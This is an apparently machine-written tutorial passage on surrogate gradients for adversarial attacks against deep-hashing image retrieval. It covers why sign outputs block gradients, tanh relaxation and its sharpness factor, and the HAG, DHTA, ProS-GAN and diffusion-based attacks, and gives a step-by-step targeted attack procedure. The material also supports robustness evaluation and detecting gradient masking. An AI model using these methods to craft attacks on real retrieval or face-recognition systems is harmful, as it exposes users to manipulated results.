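# Surrogate gradients for attacking models with binarised outputs: the tanh relaxation, its scaling factor and straight-through estimators

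## What is a binarised output, and why does it stop a gradient attack?

Some neural networks turn their output into bits. The last layer computes a list of real numbers, and a sign function then replaces each number with +1 if it is above zero or −1 if it is below. Engineers accept the loss of detail because the resulting codes take up little space and a processor can compare two of them almost instantly. A picture reduced to 48 bits, for example, takes up six bytes.

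The same step makes it hard to attack the network, or to test how well it would withstand an attack. The standard method follows the gradient, the list of slopes that describes how the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. A sign function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its slope there is zero and the gradient gives the attack no direction to follow. Attackers get round this with a surrogate gradient, which replaces the true slope with another, usually that of the smooth S-shaped function tanh. The surrogate can also fail, and it is then easy to conclude that the network is robust when the attack was weak.

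### Pictures stored as bits

Image retrieval will serve as the running example. A user submits a picture, the query, and the system returns the most similar pictures from a large database. Comparing the pictures themselves would be slow, so engineers use deep hashing: they train a neural network to give every picture a short binary code, with similar codes for similar pictures. Cao, Long and colleagues (2017), in *HashNet*, lay out a typical pipeline. A convolutional network extracts features from the picture, a final "hash layer" condenses them into K real numbers, and the sign function turns those into K bits. The K real numbers are the pre-sign output, z. The bits are the hash code, b, so that b = sign(z). (Conventions differ for a value of exactly zero. Cao and colleagues send it to +1, while Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Hash*, another method for training such networks,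 send it to −1. Almost nothing hangs on the choice.)

To compare two codes, the system counts the positions in which they differ. That count is the Hamming distance. Suppose K = 4, and take these two codes:

b = (+1, −1, +1, +1)
h = (+1, +1, −1, +1)

They differ in the second and third positions, so their Hamming distance is 2. We can also get this distance from the inner product b·h, which is the sum of the position-by-position products. Here the products are +1, −1, −1 and +1, so b·h is 0 and the distance is (4 − 0)/2 = 2.

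This works for codes of any length. A position where the two codes agree contributes (+1)(+1) or (−1)(−1) to the inner product, which is +1 either way. A position where they differ contributes −1. If d positions differ, then K − d agree, and the inner product is (K − d) − d = K − 2d. Solving for d gives

d = ½ (K − b·h).

Ranking by smallest Hamming distance therefore produces the same list as ranking by largest inner product. The inner product is more useful to an attacker because it accepts any real numbers, while counting differences makes sense only for bits. The attacker can later replace the bits with continuous values without changing the formula.

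At search time the system computes the query's code, measures its Hamming distance to every code in the database, and sorts the pictures by distance. *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (2023) describes the usual cut-off, returning only the k nearest pictures. Four-bit codes allow only five distances, from 0 to 4, so most pictures in a large database would tie with others. Experiments more often use codes of 16 to 64 bits.

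### Scoring a ranked list

Unlike a classifier, whose single answer is right or wrong, a retrieval system returns a ranked list, and its quality depends on how many relevant pictures the list contains and how near the top they are. The usual score is mean average precision (MAP). For example, if a user submits a picture of a cat and gets back, in order, a cat, a dog, a cat, a cat and a dog, the relevant results are in places 1, 3 and 4. The shares of relevant results up to those places are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4. Their average, about 0.81, is the average precision for this query, and MAP is the mean of the average precision over all queries.

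If an attacker only wants to spoil the results, a fall in MAP measures success. For attackers who want the system to return pictures of a chosen kind, *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced t-MAP. It scores the list against the attacker's chosen label instead of the query's true one, so a high score means a successful attack. If the attacker in the example wants dogs, the relevant results are in places two and five, and the score is the average of the shares 1/2 and 2/5, which is 0.45.

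We need a baseline to interpret the two scores. Bai and colleagues attacked 48-bit systems on two image datasets, ImageNet and NUS-WIDE. They used 100 randomly chosen queries for each dataset and a random wrong label as the target.

| | ImageNet | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|
| MAP, unaltered queries | 67.80% | 82.06% |
| t-MAP, unaltered queries | 1.64% | 38.32% |
| t-MAP, queries with random noise | 1.89% | 38.25% |
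| t-MAP, attacked queries | 82.31% | 86.80% |

A t-MAP of 38% means no effect on NUS-WIDE, where one picture can carry several labels, but would mean a fairly effective attack on ImageNet. The random noise in the table came from the same range of pixel changes that the attack could use, yet it had no effect. Changing the code depends on the direction of the pixel changes, and the attack needs the gradient to find that direction.

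### The attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model go wrong. For a classifier, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require that the altered input be close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier's answer differ from the true label. A retrieval system has no single answer to get wrong, so attackers replace the second condition with a condition on the altered picture's code. The code must land far from the codes of similar pictures in an untargeted attack, or close to the codes of pictures with the attacker's chosen label in a targeted one. Research on hashing still divides attacks into these two types, and *DiffHash* (2025), a targeted attack that uses text and a diffusion model, groups earlier work the same way.

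As an example of the harm, Bai and colleagues imagine a child who searches with an altered cartoon and gets violent pictures back. *CgAT* (Wang, Lin and Li, 2023), which presents a method for defending hashing models, gives the example of face recognition, where an altered photograph could match a particular person in the database and let an intruder in.

Most work on hashing defines "slightly" by limiting how much each pixel value may change in either direction. This limit is written ε and known as an ℓ∞ bound, and every pixel may change by the full amount. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common choice is ε = 0.031, or about 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Bai and colleagues used 0.032 on normalised data.

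NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit queries and see the outputs. White-box access is a strong assumption about a real intruder, but NIST explains that studying it tests a system against the worst case. White-box access also lets the attacker try to compute exact gradients.

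The attacker next picks a target code, h. For a targeted attack, Bai and colleagues took the codes of nine pictures with the wanted label and set each bit of h to the majority value, +1 or −1. They proved that this code has the smallest possible total Hamming distance to the nine. For an untargeted attack, h can be a code that represents pictures with the query's own label, and the attacker drives the output away from it.

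In the targeted case the attacker wants to make h·b as large as possible, or equivalently to minimise the loss

L = −(1/K) h·b.

By the formula for Hamming distance, this equals 2d/K − 1. In the 4-bit example, d = 2, so the loss is 0, and each bit that flips to agree with h lowers it by 0.5.

The usual tool for the minimisation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack on classifiers, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark. Each round has three steps. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. Each pixel then moves by a fixed small amount η, up or down, whichever lowers the loss. Finally, any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back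 to the edge of the allowed range. In symbols,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − η · sign(∇ₓL) ),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient and Π is the return to the allowed range, the "projection" of the name. Mądry and colleagues write a plus where this formula has a minus, because someone attacking a classifier wants to raise its loss. An older method, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, takes a single step of size ε and stops.

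The formula contains its own sign function, which is easy to confuse with the model's. The model's sign function turns z into bits and stops the gradient attack. The attacker's sign function acts on the gradient, keeping the direction for each pixel and discarding the size.

Mądry and colleagues give a reason to trust PGD as a test of robustness. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. But the conjecture only compares gradient attacks with one another. If the gradient is useless, they all fail, and their failure is not evidence that the network is robust.

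### The slope of a sign function

The gradient reaches the pixels through the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes of successive steps. The loss depends on the bits, each bit depends on its own pre-sign output, and each pre-sign output depends on the pixels. For pixel i,

∂L/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂L/∂bₖ) · (dbₖ/dzₖ) · (∂zₖ/∂xᵢ),

with the sum running over the K bits.

For the loss above, the first factor is −hₖ/K, which is never zero. The third factor is the ordinary gradient of a neural network, so neither of these stops the attack. The middle factor is the slope of the sign function. If zₖ is 0.8, a small nudge to 0.81 or 0.79 leaves the bit at +1, so the slope is zero. The same holds at −0.3, at 0.05 and at every other value except zero.

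The slope of the sign function is undefined at zero. With the convention that sign(0) = +1, a small step δ to the right leaves the output unchanged, giving a slope of zero. A step of δ to the left lowers the output by 2, giving a slope of 2/δ, which grows without limit as δ shrinks. In practice, a pre-sign output is hardly ever exactly zero, and an attacker could not use an infinite slope if it were.

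Every term in the sum therefore contains a factor of zero, so the gradient is exactly zero for every pixel. Using a different picture, a deeper network or another loss computed only from the bits does not help, because the middle factor is still zero.

In the 4-bit example, suppose the pre-sign output is z = (0.8, −0.3, 0.05, 1.2), which gives the code b = (+1, −1, +1, +1) from before. The attacker needs to flip the second and third bits. The third would flip if its value fell by a little more than 0.05. Lowering it to 0.01 leaves the Hamming distance at 2 and the loss at 0, but lowering it to −0.01 reduces the distance to 1. As a function of the pixels, the loss therefore consists of flat regions separated by jumps, and the gradient inside a flat region gives neither the distance to the nearest jump nor its direction.

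So a zero gradient doesn't mean the picture is safe. The information an attack needs is in z, one step before the bits, but the sign function blocks it during backpropagation.

People who train hashing networks met this obstacle first. Training follows gradients with respect to the network's weights instead of the pixels, but those gradients pass through the same middle factor. Su and colleagues call the zero slope "fatal" to a network that learns by gradient descent, and Cao and colleagues treat it as the central difficulty in learning exact binary codes. Attackers borrowed the remedies used in training, chiefly the tanh relaxation, which computes the gradient as if the model ended in tanh(αz) instead of sign(z), where α is a sharpness factor.

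### A slope too small to compute

A smooth function can also lose almost all of its gradient, for a different reason. The function tanh rises from −1 to +1, steeply around zero and more gently towards the ends. Its slope at x is 1 − tanh²(x), which is close to 4e⁻²ˣ for large x. The slope is 0.42 at x = 1, about 0.01 at x = 3 and about 0.00018 at x = 5. The function is saturated where its slope is nearly zero. Even there, the slope is positive, so the gradient still points in the right direction.

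When x is above about 9, a computer using standard 32-bit numbers stores tanh(x) as exactly 1. These numbers keep 24 significant binary digits, so the largest one below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.99999994. Anything closer to 1 than 2⁻²⁵, half the gap between those two numbers, rounds to 1. The distance between tanh(x) and 1 is close to 2e⁻²ˣ. Setting this equal to 2⁻²⁵ gives e⁻²ˣ = 2⁻²⁶, so x = 13 ln 2, or about 9.01.

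Machine-learning software then computes the slope from the stored output. TensorFlow's documentation for *tf.raw_ops.TanhGrad* says that the operation multiplies the incoming gradient by 1 − y·y, where y is tanh(x). PyTorch does the same, according to C code that a user quotes in the forum thread *Backward pass for hyperbolic tangent?*. If y is already exactly 1, this rule multiplies the gradient by 1 − 1 = 0.

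The following values assume that the software rounds tanh correctly to the nearest 32-bit number.

| x | tanh(x) as stored | true slope | slope computed as 1 − y·y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7615942 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.9999092 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 |
| 8 | 0.9999998 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 9 | 0.9999999 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 1 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0 |

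At x = 9 the computed slope is already wrong by a factor of two, and by x = 10 it is zero. The exact cut-off depends on the software. Eigen, a widely used numerical library, at first treated tanh as ±1 outside −9 to 9. A later change moved the limit to about 7.9 or 8.0, depending on the processor's instructions, because Eigen's fast approximation of tanh reaches exactly 1 there. Numerical precision changes the cut-off much more. The same calculation puts it near 4.5 for 16-bit numbers and near 19 for 64-bit ones.

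The slope is lost when the software rounds 0.999… to 1 and then subtracts. A 32-bit number could hold any of these slopes, since the smallest value it can hold at full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, far below the true slope at x = 20. A program that computed the slope directly as 4/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ)² would get a positive answer up to about x = 44.

The sign function and a saturated tanh can thus both give the attacker a useless array of zeros. The sign function's slope really is zero, so higher precision doesn't help. The slope of tanh is only rounded to zero, and the attacker can get a nonzero slope by using higher precision, another formula or a smaller input to tanh.

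Rounding can also make gradients zero in ordinary classifiers, whose outputs aren't binarised. Most classifiers end in softmax, a function that turns final scores into probabilities, and softmax saturates when one score is far above the rest. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this in networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One image of a filled bubble received scores of 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computation returned 0 for "blank" and 1 for "marked". The gradient of the loss at this layer is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, here (1, 0) minus (1, 0), which is zero. A second, similar-looking image received scores of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave "blank" a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and left a nonzero gradient.

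This rounding differs from the one in tanh because the number itself is too small to store, which is called underflow. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that e⁻ˣ underflows when x reaches about 17 for 16-bit numbers, 103 for 32-bit and 744 for 64-bit. The gap between the first ballot image's scores was about 98, slightly below the 32-bit limit. A likely explanation for the underflow is that some hardware and software replace numbers below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ with zero, although the 32-bit format can store them at reduced precision. An attacker therefore cannot work out the exact underflow point from the mathematics alone.

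The chain rule multiplies each layer's slope by the gradient passed back from the layer after it, so a gradient that is entirely zero at the last layer is still zero when it reaches the pixels.

### Why PGD survives a small gradient and not a zero one

PGD keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient. If saturation shrinks the whole gradient by a factor of 10¹⁵, so that 0.3 becomes 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, every pixel still moves by the same η in the same direction. But the sign of zero is zero, so if the whole gradient is zero, no pixel moves. The next round then starts from the same picture and computes the same zero gradient, and the attack makes no progress however many rounds it runs.

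The difference can appear within a single model. Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps against their ballot networks, using 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles, and checked for gradients that were zero at every pixel. On a small convolutional network trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, all 500 marked bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step, while none of the blank ones did. The network's average probability for the wrong answer was 0.0 on the marked bubbles and about 10⁻²¹ on the blank ones. On a deeper network, a ResNet-20, all 1,000 bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step. Starting from a random point near the picture may give the attack a nonzero gradient, but Mahmood and colleagues warn that zeros are so frequent in these networks that they can return after the first step.

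An earlier case is a defence that two researchers proposed in 2017, which trains networks to keep their internal units saturated. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, built such a network with sigmoid units, which have the same S-shape as tanh but run from 0 to 1. Its accuracy was 97.2% on normal images and 96.6% under FGSM, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 2.5% under the same attack. For 97.9% of the images, every element of the gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM had returned the image unchanged. When they computed the gradients with less steep sigmoids and used the resulting images against the saturated network, its accuracy fell to 1.7%.

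In the few images that still had some gradient, the non-zero elements were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network. FGSM still succeeded on 62% of these images, though this was well below its success rate against the ordinary network. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient element, so a small gradient works as well as a large one if its signs are right. Brendel and Bethge suspected that part of the remaining gradient was rounding error, whose sign is no guide for an attack.

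Hash codes add a further condition, because the gradient for each pixel is a sum over bits and saturation can shrink some terms more than others. If one bit's slope is 0.4 and another's is 10⁻⁷, the first determines the gradient's sign for nearly every pixel and the second has almost no effect, even if the attacker needs to flip the second bit.

Some attacks called PGD use the size of the gradient as well as its sign. Wang and colleagues define their hashing attack with the sign of the gradient, as Mądry and colleagues do. Bai and colleagues report a learning rate of 1 with pixel changes limited to 0.032. With sign steps, a rate of 1 would move every pixel to the edge of its allowed range at every step, so their steps were probably proportional to the gradient. In such an attack, a gradient of 10⁻¹⁶ is as useless as a zero gradient, because 2,000 steps of that size would not visibly change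 a pixel. This may be one reason why hashing researchers worry about vanishing gradients, a term that covers gradients too small to use as well as those that are zero.

Gradient masking occurs when a model appears robust only because the attacker's gradients are uninformative. Athalye and colleagues group both causes described here, steps with no usable derivative and numerical instability, under one type of gradient masking, which they call shattered gradients. An attacker with a better gradient can still find the adversarial examples, as Brendel and Bethge's second attempt showed, so an evaluator who reports a high score under PGD needs separate tests to rule out masking.

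## How does replacing sign with tanh give the attacker a gradient?

The attacker leaves the model as it is and changes only the loss. Wherever the loss contains a bit, sign(zₖ), the attacker writes tanh(αzₖ) instead. For any positive α, this value lies between −1 and +1 and has the same sign as zₖ, so it still points to the right bit. Its slope with respect to zₖ is

α (1 − tanh²(αzₖ)),

which is positive everywhere. This slope takes the place of the zero in the middle of the chain rule, and the gradient can now travel from the loss to the pixels.

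In the 4-bit example, the pre-sign output was z = (0.8, −0.3, 0.05, 1.2) and the target code was h = (+1, +1, −1, +1). With α = 1, the loss L = −(1/K) h·tanh(αz) has these slopes:

| Bit | zₖ | Target | tanh(zₖ) | Slope of tanh | ∂L/∂zₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +1 | 0.664 | 0.559 | −0.140 |
| 2 | −0.3 | +1 | −0.291 | 0.915 | −0.229 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −1 | 0.050 | 0.998 | +0.249 |
| 4 | 1.2 | +1 | 0.834 | 0.305 | −0.076 |

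To lower the loss, the attacker moves each zₖ in the direction opposite to the sign in the last column. This raises the second value and lowers the third, whose bits are the two that need to flip. The relaxed loss also falls before a bit flips. Lowering the third value from 0.05 to 0.01 leaves the true loss at 0 but reduces the relaxed loss from −0.289 to −0.299.

### HAG, the first attack on hash codes

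Yang, Liu and colleagues introduced hash adversary generation (HAG), an untargeted attack, in *Adversarial Examples for Hamming Space Search* (2020), which later papers often date to 2018. According to Wang, Bai and colleagues in *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (2023), it was the first adversarial attack on deep hashing. The HAG article is closed access, so the open accounts of its mathematics come from papers that built on it.

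One of these accounts is by Xiao, Wang and Gao, in *Evade Deep Image Retrieval by Stashing Private Images in the Hash Space*, who wanted to use such attacks to keep private photographs out of search results. If b is the code of the original picture and b′ the code of the altered one, HAG maximises the Hamming distance between them. By the inner-product formula, this means maximising −(1/K) b·b′. They also give a least-squares version, which minimises

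( (1/K) b·b′ + 1 )².

The square reaches zero when b′ is the opposite of b in every position. Once tanh replaces the sign function, the gradients of the two versions differ only by a positive factor, so an attack that uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient takes the same steps with either version.

Bai and colleagues adopted the factor α inside tanh to deal with vanishing gradients, and they credit HAG with it. HAG also had a mask that selects which bits the loss should push.

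HAG works well by the usual measure, MAP. In tests by Wang, Bai and colleagues on 32-bit systems, it cut MAP from 76.72% to 14.32% on NUS-WIDE and from 57.93% to 13.59% on MS-COCO, another collection of photographs with several labels each. It flips most of the code's bits, but not all. Xiao and colleagues found that the average distance from the original code levelled off at about 40 of 48 bits on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 35 on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Two random codes would differ in about 24 bits, so both distances are still larger than chance would produce.

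HAG's weakness for keeping photographs private is that it pushes a photograph's code away from its starting point without controlling where it lands. The code could end up among those of another category, and someone who searched every category could still find the photograph, in most cases within 100 queries.

### Choosing the target code by majority vote

Bai and colleagues' deep hashing targeted attack (DHTA) first chooses a target code, which is the majority code of several pictures with the wanted label. Using the code of a single picture would be simpler, but that picture may be an outlier or lie close to the boundary with another category, and the attack would then steer towards a poor example of the label.

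Suppose the attacker has three 4-bit codes:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Distance to h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First code | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Second code | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Third code | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Majority, h | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | |

The vote gives the target code from the running example. This code doesn't match any of the three pictures' codes, but its total distance to them is 3. Using one of their codes as the target would have given a total of 4, because each differs from each of the other two in two positions.

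The majority code always has the smallest total distance. This distance is a sum over bits, and each bit adds one unit for every code that disagrees with the target there, so the majority value adds the least. The choice at one bit doesn't affect what the others add, so choosing the majority value at every bit minimises the total. In a tie, both values add the same amount, and Bai and colleagues choose +1. Ties cannot happen with nine codes.

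The majority vote minimises distance only to the codes of pictures with the wanted label, so the resulting code could in principle also lie close to a second category. Several later attacks, including the one by Wang, Bai and colleagues, also push the target code away from the codes of unrelated pictures.

### From Hamming distance to a usable loss

Write f for the network up to the pre-sign output, so that z = f(x′) for an altered picture x′. The true loss, which falls as the Hamming distance to h falls, is then

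−(1/K) h·sign(f(x′)).

DHTA replaces the sign function:

minimise −(1/K) h·tanh(αf(x′)), with |x′ − x| ≤ ε at every pixel.

Replacing sign with tanh is the only approximation in this objective. The attacker can negate the loss to drive the output away from h instead of towards it. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) uses the formula for both purposes.

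The complete attack runs as follows.

1. Run nine pictures with the wanted label through the model and take the majority of their codes as h.
2. Start with x′ equal to the original query x.
3. Run x′ through the network to get z, and compute −(1/K) h·tanh(αz).
4. Backpropagate this loss to get its gradient with respect to every pixel.
5. Update the pixels with a PGD step, which keeps every change within ε.
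6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, raising α in stages during the later rounds.
7. Submit the final x′ to the unmodified retrieval system, which applies the real sign function and ranks the database by Hamming distance.

The tanh has gone by step 7. It exists only inside the attacker's loss, and the attack succeeds or fails on real bits.

The relaxed loss and the true loss can disagree. In the 4-bit example, raising the first value from 0.8 to 2 lowers the relaxed loss by 0.075 but changes no bit. Lowering the third from 0.05 to −0.05 reduces the relaxed loss by only 0.025 but flips that bit to the value the attacker needs. The relaxed loss can also be far from its minimum of −1 when every bit is correct. The output (0.05, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05) matches the sign of h in every position, but its relaxed loss is only −0.05.

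A very low relaxed loss guarantees a code with few wrong bits. Every matching bit contributes less than 1 to h·tanh(αz), and every wrong bit contributes less than 0. If d bits are wrong, the sum is therefore below K − d, so d is less than K(1 + L), where L is the relaxed loss. For a 48-bit code, a loss of −0.9 leaves at most four wrong bits. A mediocre loss doesn't guarantee either a good or a bad code, so an evaluator has to compute the real code.

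### What DHTA achieved

The 48-bit scores given earlier come from VGG-11, a convolutional network whose last layer Bai and colleagues replaced with a hashing layer. The attack ran for 2,000 iterations. On ImageNet they computed t-MAP over the first 1,000 results, and for comparison they ran the attack with a single code as the target.

| ImageNet | 16 bits | 32 bits | 48 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
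| t-MAP, unaltered queries | 3.80% | 1.36% | 1.64% | 1.98% |
| t-MAP, one code as target | 44.35% | 58.32% | 62.50% | 65.61% |
| t-MAP, majority of nine codes | 63.68% | 77.76% | 82.31% | 82.10% |
| MAP, unaltered queries | 51.02% | 62.70% | 67.80% | 70.11% |

The two attacks in the table use the same loss, relaxation and number of steps, so the gain of nearly 20 points at 48 bits comes from the choice of target code.

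Altered queries retrieve the attacker's label more accurately than unaltered queries retrieve their own (82.31% against 67.80%). A likely reason is that the majority code sits near the middle of the label's codes, while an ordinary picture's code can fall anywhere among them or outside them. Consistent with this, t-MAP was higher than the MAP for unaltered queries whenever the majority code was computed from three or more codes.

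The attack can succeed with fewer than 2,000 iterations and with target labels that the model did not see in training. At 48 bits, 100 iterations gave 70.65%. When Bai and colleagues took target labels from ten ImageNet classes excluded from the model's training, nine voting codes gave 55.12%. The changes to the images were small, with a root mean square of 0.00835 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

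DHTA also worked on video retrieval, where the model combines features from successive frames before computing a code. With 64-bit codes on JHMDB, a dataset of human action clips, it raised t-MAP from 6.89% to 66.06%, while using a single target code reached 44.38%.

DHTA also works as an untargeted attack, because a query that retrieves the wrong label no longer retrieves the right one. On ImageNet at 48 bits, it cut MAP from 67.80% to 2.30%, slightly below HAG's 3.89%. HAG did better on JHMDB at every code length.

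### ProS-GAN: a generator in place of the loop

Later attacks changed much of this design, but each still needs a gradient despite the binary code. The simplest solution is to leave the sign function out of the loss without replacing it. Xiao and Wang explain in a footnote to *You See What I Want You to See* that they optimise the output of HashNet just before the sign function.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing*, do much the same in ProS-GAN. Their attack trains a second neural network, the generator, to take a picture and a target label and produce the altered picture in a single pass. Part of the generator's training loss is

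−(1/K) h·f(x′) + 1,

with the attacked model's continuous output f(x′) standing in for its code. There is no α in this loss, but there is a tanh. The hashing layer of the attacked model ends in one, so the values that reach the sign function already lie between −1 and +1. Seen from the layer before, the loss is a tanh relaxation with α fixed at 1.

The gradient continues past the altered picture into the generator's weights. ProS-GAN is fast because the attacker no longer needs a gradient once training is over. Another component, PrototypeNet, learns the target code from the label. It is trained to place the code close to pictures with the label and far from the rest, which the majority vote isn't designed to do.

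The results below are for 32-bit codes. FLICKR-25K is another collection of photographs, each with several labels. The rows for the codes themselves give the score an attack would get if it reached its target code exactly.

| t-MAP | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered queries | 63.49% | 55.67% | 42.67% |
| DHTA, 2,000 iterations | 88.35% | 75.65% | 63.22% |
| DHTA, 100 sign steps | 88.65% | 77.26% | 64.50% |
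| ProS-GAN | 91.10% | 78.25% | 71.65% |
| Majority code itself | 88.68% | 78.40% | 64.41% |
| PrototypeNet's code itself | 92.91% | 81.34% | 71.93% |

On FLICKR-25K, DHTA used the relaxed gradient and came within 0.33 points of the best result its target code allowed, so a better gradient could hardly have helped. ProS-GAN did better there because it used a better target code.

ProS-GAN's speed advantage depends on which version of DHTA it is compared with. On FLICKR-25K, ProS-GAN needed 0.006 seconds per picture, while DHTA with 2,000 iterations needed almost 10 seconds, about 1,660 times as long. But DHTA with 100 sign steps took 0.27 seconds and scored slightly higher than the 2,000-iteration version on all three datasets, though its changes to the picture were about three times as large. ProS-GAN's changes were nearly as large as those of the 100-step version. ProS-GAN also has to be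 trained first, which took about ten hours on NUS-WIDE in tests reported in *DiffHash*.

ProS-GAN's altered pictures worked better than DHTA's against models other than the one attacked. Wang, Zhang and colleagues made the pictures against a 32-bit system built on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and submitted them to a 12-bit system built on VGG-11. ProS-GAN's pictures raised t-MAP by 8.84 points, while DHTA's raised it by 0.47.

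### HUANG and DiffHash: attacks through a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Huang and Shen (2025), in *HUANG*, nudge each of these steps so that the finished picture resembles the original but has a code close to that of a target picture. The nudge includes the gradient of

−(1/K) H(x_target)·H(x_t) + 1,

where x_t is the partly denoised picture and H gives the hash code.

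Huang and Shen define H with the sign function and name no substitute for it, so the gradient of this term, as written, is zero everywhere. Their ablation, which removed parts of the attack one at a time, suggests that their program did something else. Without the adversarial perturbation, t-MAP on FLICKR-25K fell from 78.15% to 61.74%, which could not happen if the term contributed nothing. They probably used the continuous output before the sign function, as ProS-GAN does. The published update also adds the gradient of a distance that the attack is meant to reduce, which is another sign that the formulas and the program differ. Anyone who reimplements the attack will have to choose a surrogate, and may not choose the same one.

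Huang and Shen present HUANG as a black-box attack. Against a 32-bit model trained with DPSH, a common hashing method, it reached 78.15% on FLICKR-25K, 63.49% on NUS-WIDE and 55.90% on MS-COCO. The best earlier attack in their comparison scored 63.07%, 51.28% and 45.68%.

*DiffHash* calls the zero slope "gradient blockage" and proposes avoiding it by optimising the diffusion model's latent representation, a compressed description of the picture, instead of the pixels. This change alone cannot be enough, because the gradient still has to pass through the sign function, whose slope is zero.

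A small additional network called HashAlignNet lets the gradient through. In the attack's algorithm, the loss uses the code from this network, whose outputs are real numbers. One training loss pulls each output towards −1 or +1, and another pulls the outputs towards the attacked model's codes. HashAlignNet is thus a learned substitute for the whole hashing model, whereas tanh replaces only the last step. In an ablation, t-MAP was 82.10% with HashAlignNet and 22.16% without it. But the network also links the target's text description to the hash codes, so the drop can't be attributed to the gradient alone.

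On 32-bit codes, DiffHash scored 79.97% on NUS-WIDE, 62.67% on FLICKR-25K and 59.42% on MS-COCO. HUANG scored 58.61%, 61.15% and 49.36% in the same tests. DiffHash took about 20 seconds per picture and HUANG about 30.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for a single attack. All four papers report DHTA on NUS-WIDE with 32-bit codes:

| Source | t-MAP, unaltered | t-MAP, DHTA | t-MAP, source's own attack |
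|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 36.03% | 85.66% | 85.66% (DHTA) |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 55.67% | 75.65% | 78.25% (ProS-GAN) |
| Huang and Shen | 46.39% | 48.42% | 63.49% (HUANG) |
| *DiffHash* | 26.70% | 36.13% | 79.97% (DiffHash) |

DHTA gained almost 50 points in the first paper and two points in the third. The papers use different hashing models and count different numbers of results towards the score. Huang and Shen's black-box setting probably explains much of the drop in their row, since DHTA's images had failed to transfer between models in the ProS-GAN tests. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against the tanh relaxation, which brought DHTA close to its target code when the attacker had the model's real gradients.

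## How sharp should the tanh be?

A large α makes tanh(αz) closely approximate the real bit, but puts most pre-sign outputs on the flat part of the curve, where there is little gradient. A small α gives every output a usable gradient, but the relaxed values are poor approximations of the bits. The attacker therefore needs an intermediate α, and the best value differs from bit to bit.

### The trade-off for one bit

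Two quantities describe the trade-off. The slope, α(1 − tanh²(αz)), is the factor the relaxation contributes to the chain rule. The fidelity gap, g = 1 − |tanh(αz)|, is the distance between the relaxed value and the real bit. The slope equals αg(2 − g), because 1 − tanh² factors into (1 − |tanh|)(1 + |tanh|). For a fixed nonzero z, raising α eventually shrinks g exponentially, which outweighs the linear factor α, so the slope approaches zero.

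At first, though, raising α increases the slope. To find the turning point, write u = α|z| and differentiate the slope with respect to α. The result is

(1 − tanh²u)(1 − 2u tanh u),

which is zero when u tanh u = ½, or u ≈ 0.77. The α with the largest slope is therefore about 0.77/|z|, and the slope there is about 0.45/|z|.

At that point |tanh(αz)| is only 0.65, so the tanh approximates the bit poorly at the α that gives the largest gradient. Narrowing the gap between them from 0.35 to 0.1 requires an α of 1.47/|z| and lowers the slope to 0.28/|z|. Narrowing it to 0.01 requires 2.65/|z| and lowers the slope to 0.053/|z|, less than an eighth of the maximum.

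The best α is inversely proportional to |z|, which varies across the bits of a code. The best α is about 3.9 for z = 0.2 and about 0.26 for z = 3, so no single value suits both. An attacker could give each bit its own α, much as some attacks on spiking networks fit the surrogate to a unit's internal activations, but the hashing attacks described so far use one value for the whole code.

### Two bits with the same α

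Suppose a code has two bits, with pre-sign outputs of 0.2 and 3. Both real bits are +1.

| α | tanh(0.2α) | tanh(3α) | Slope at z = 0.2 | Slope at z = 3 | Ratio of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
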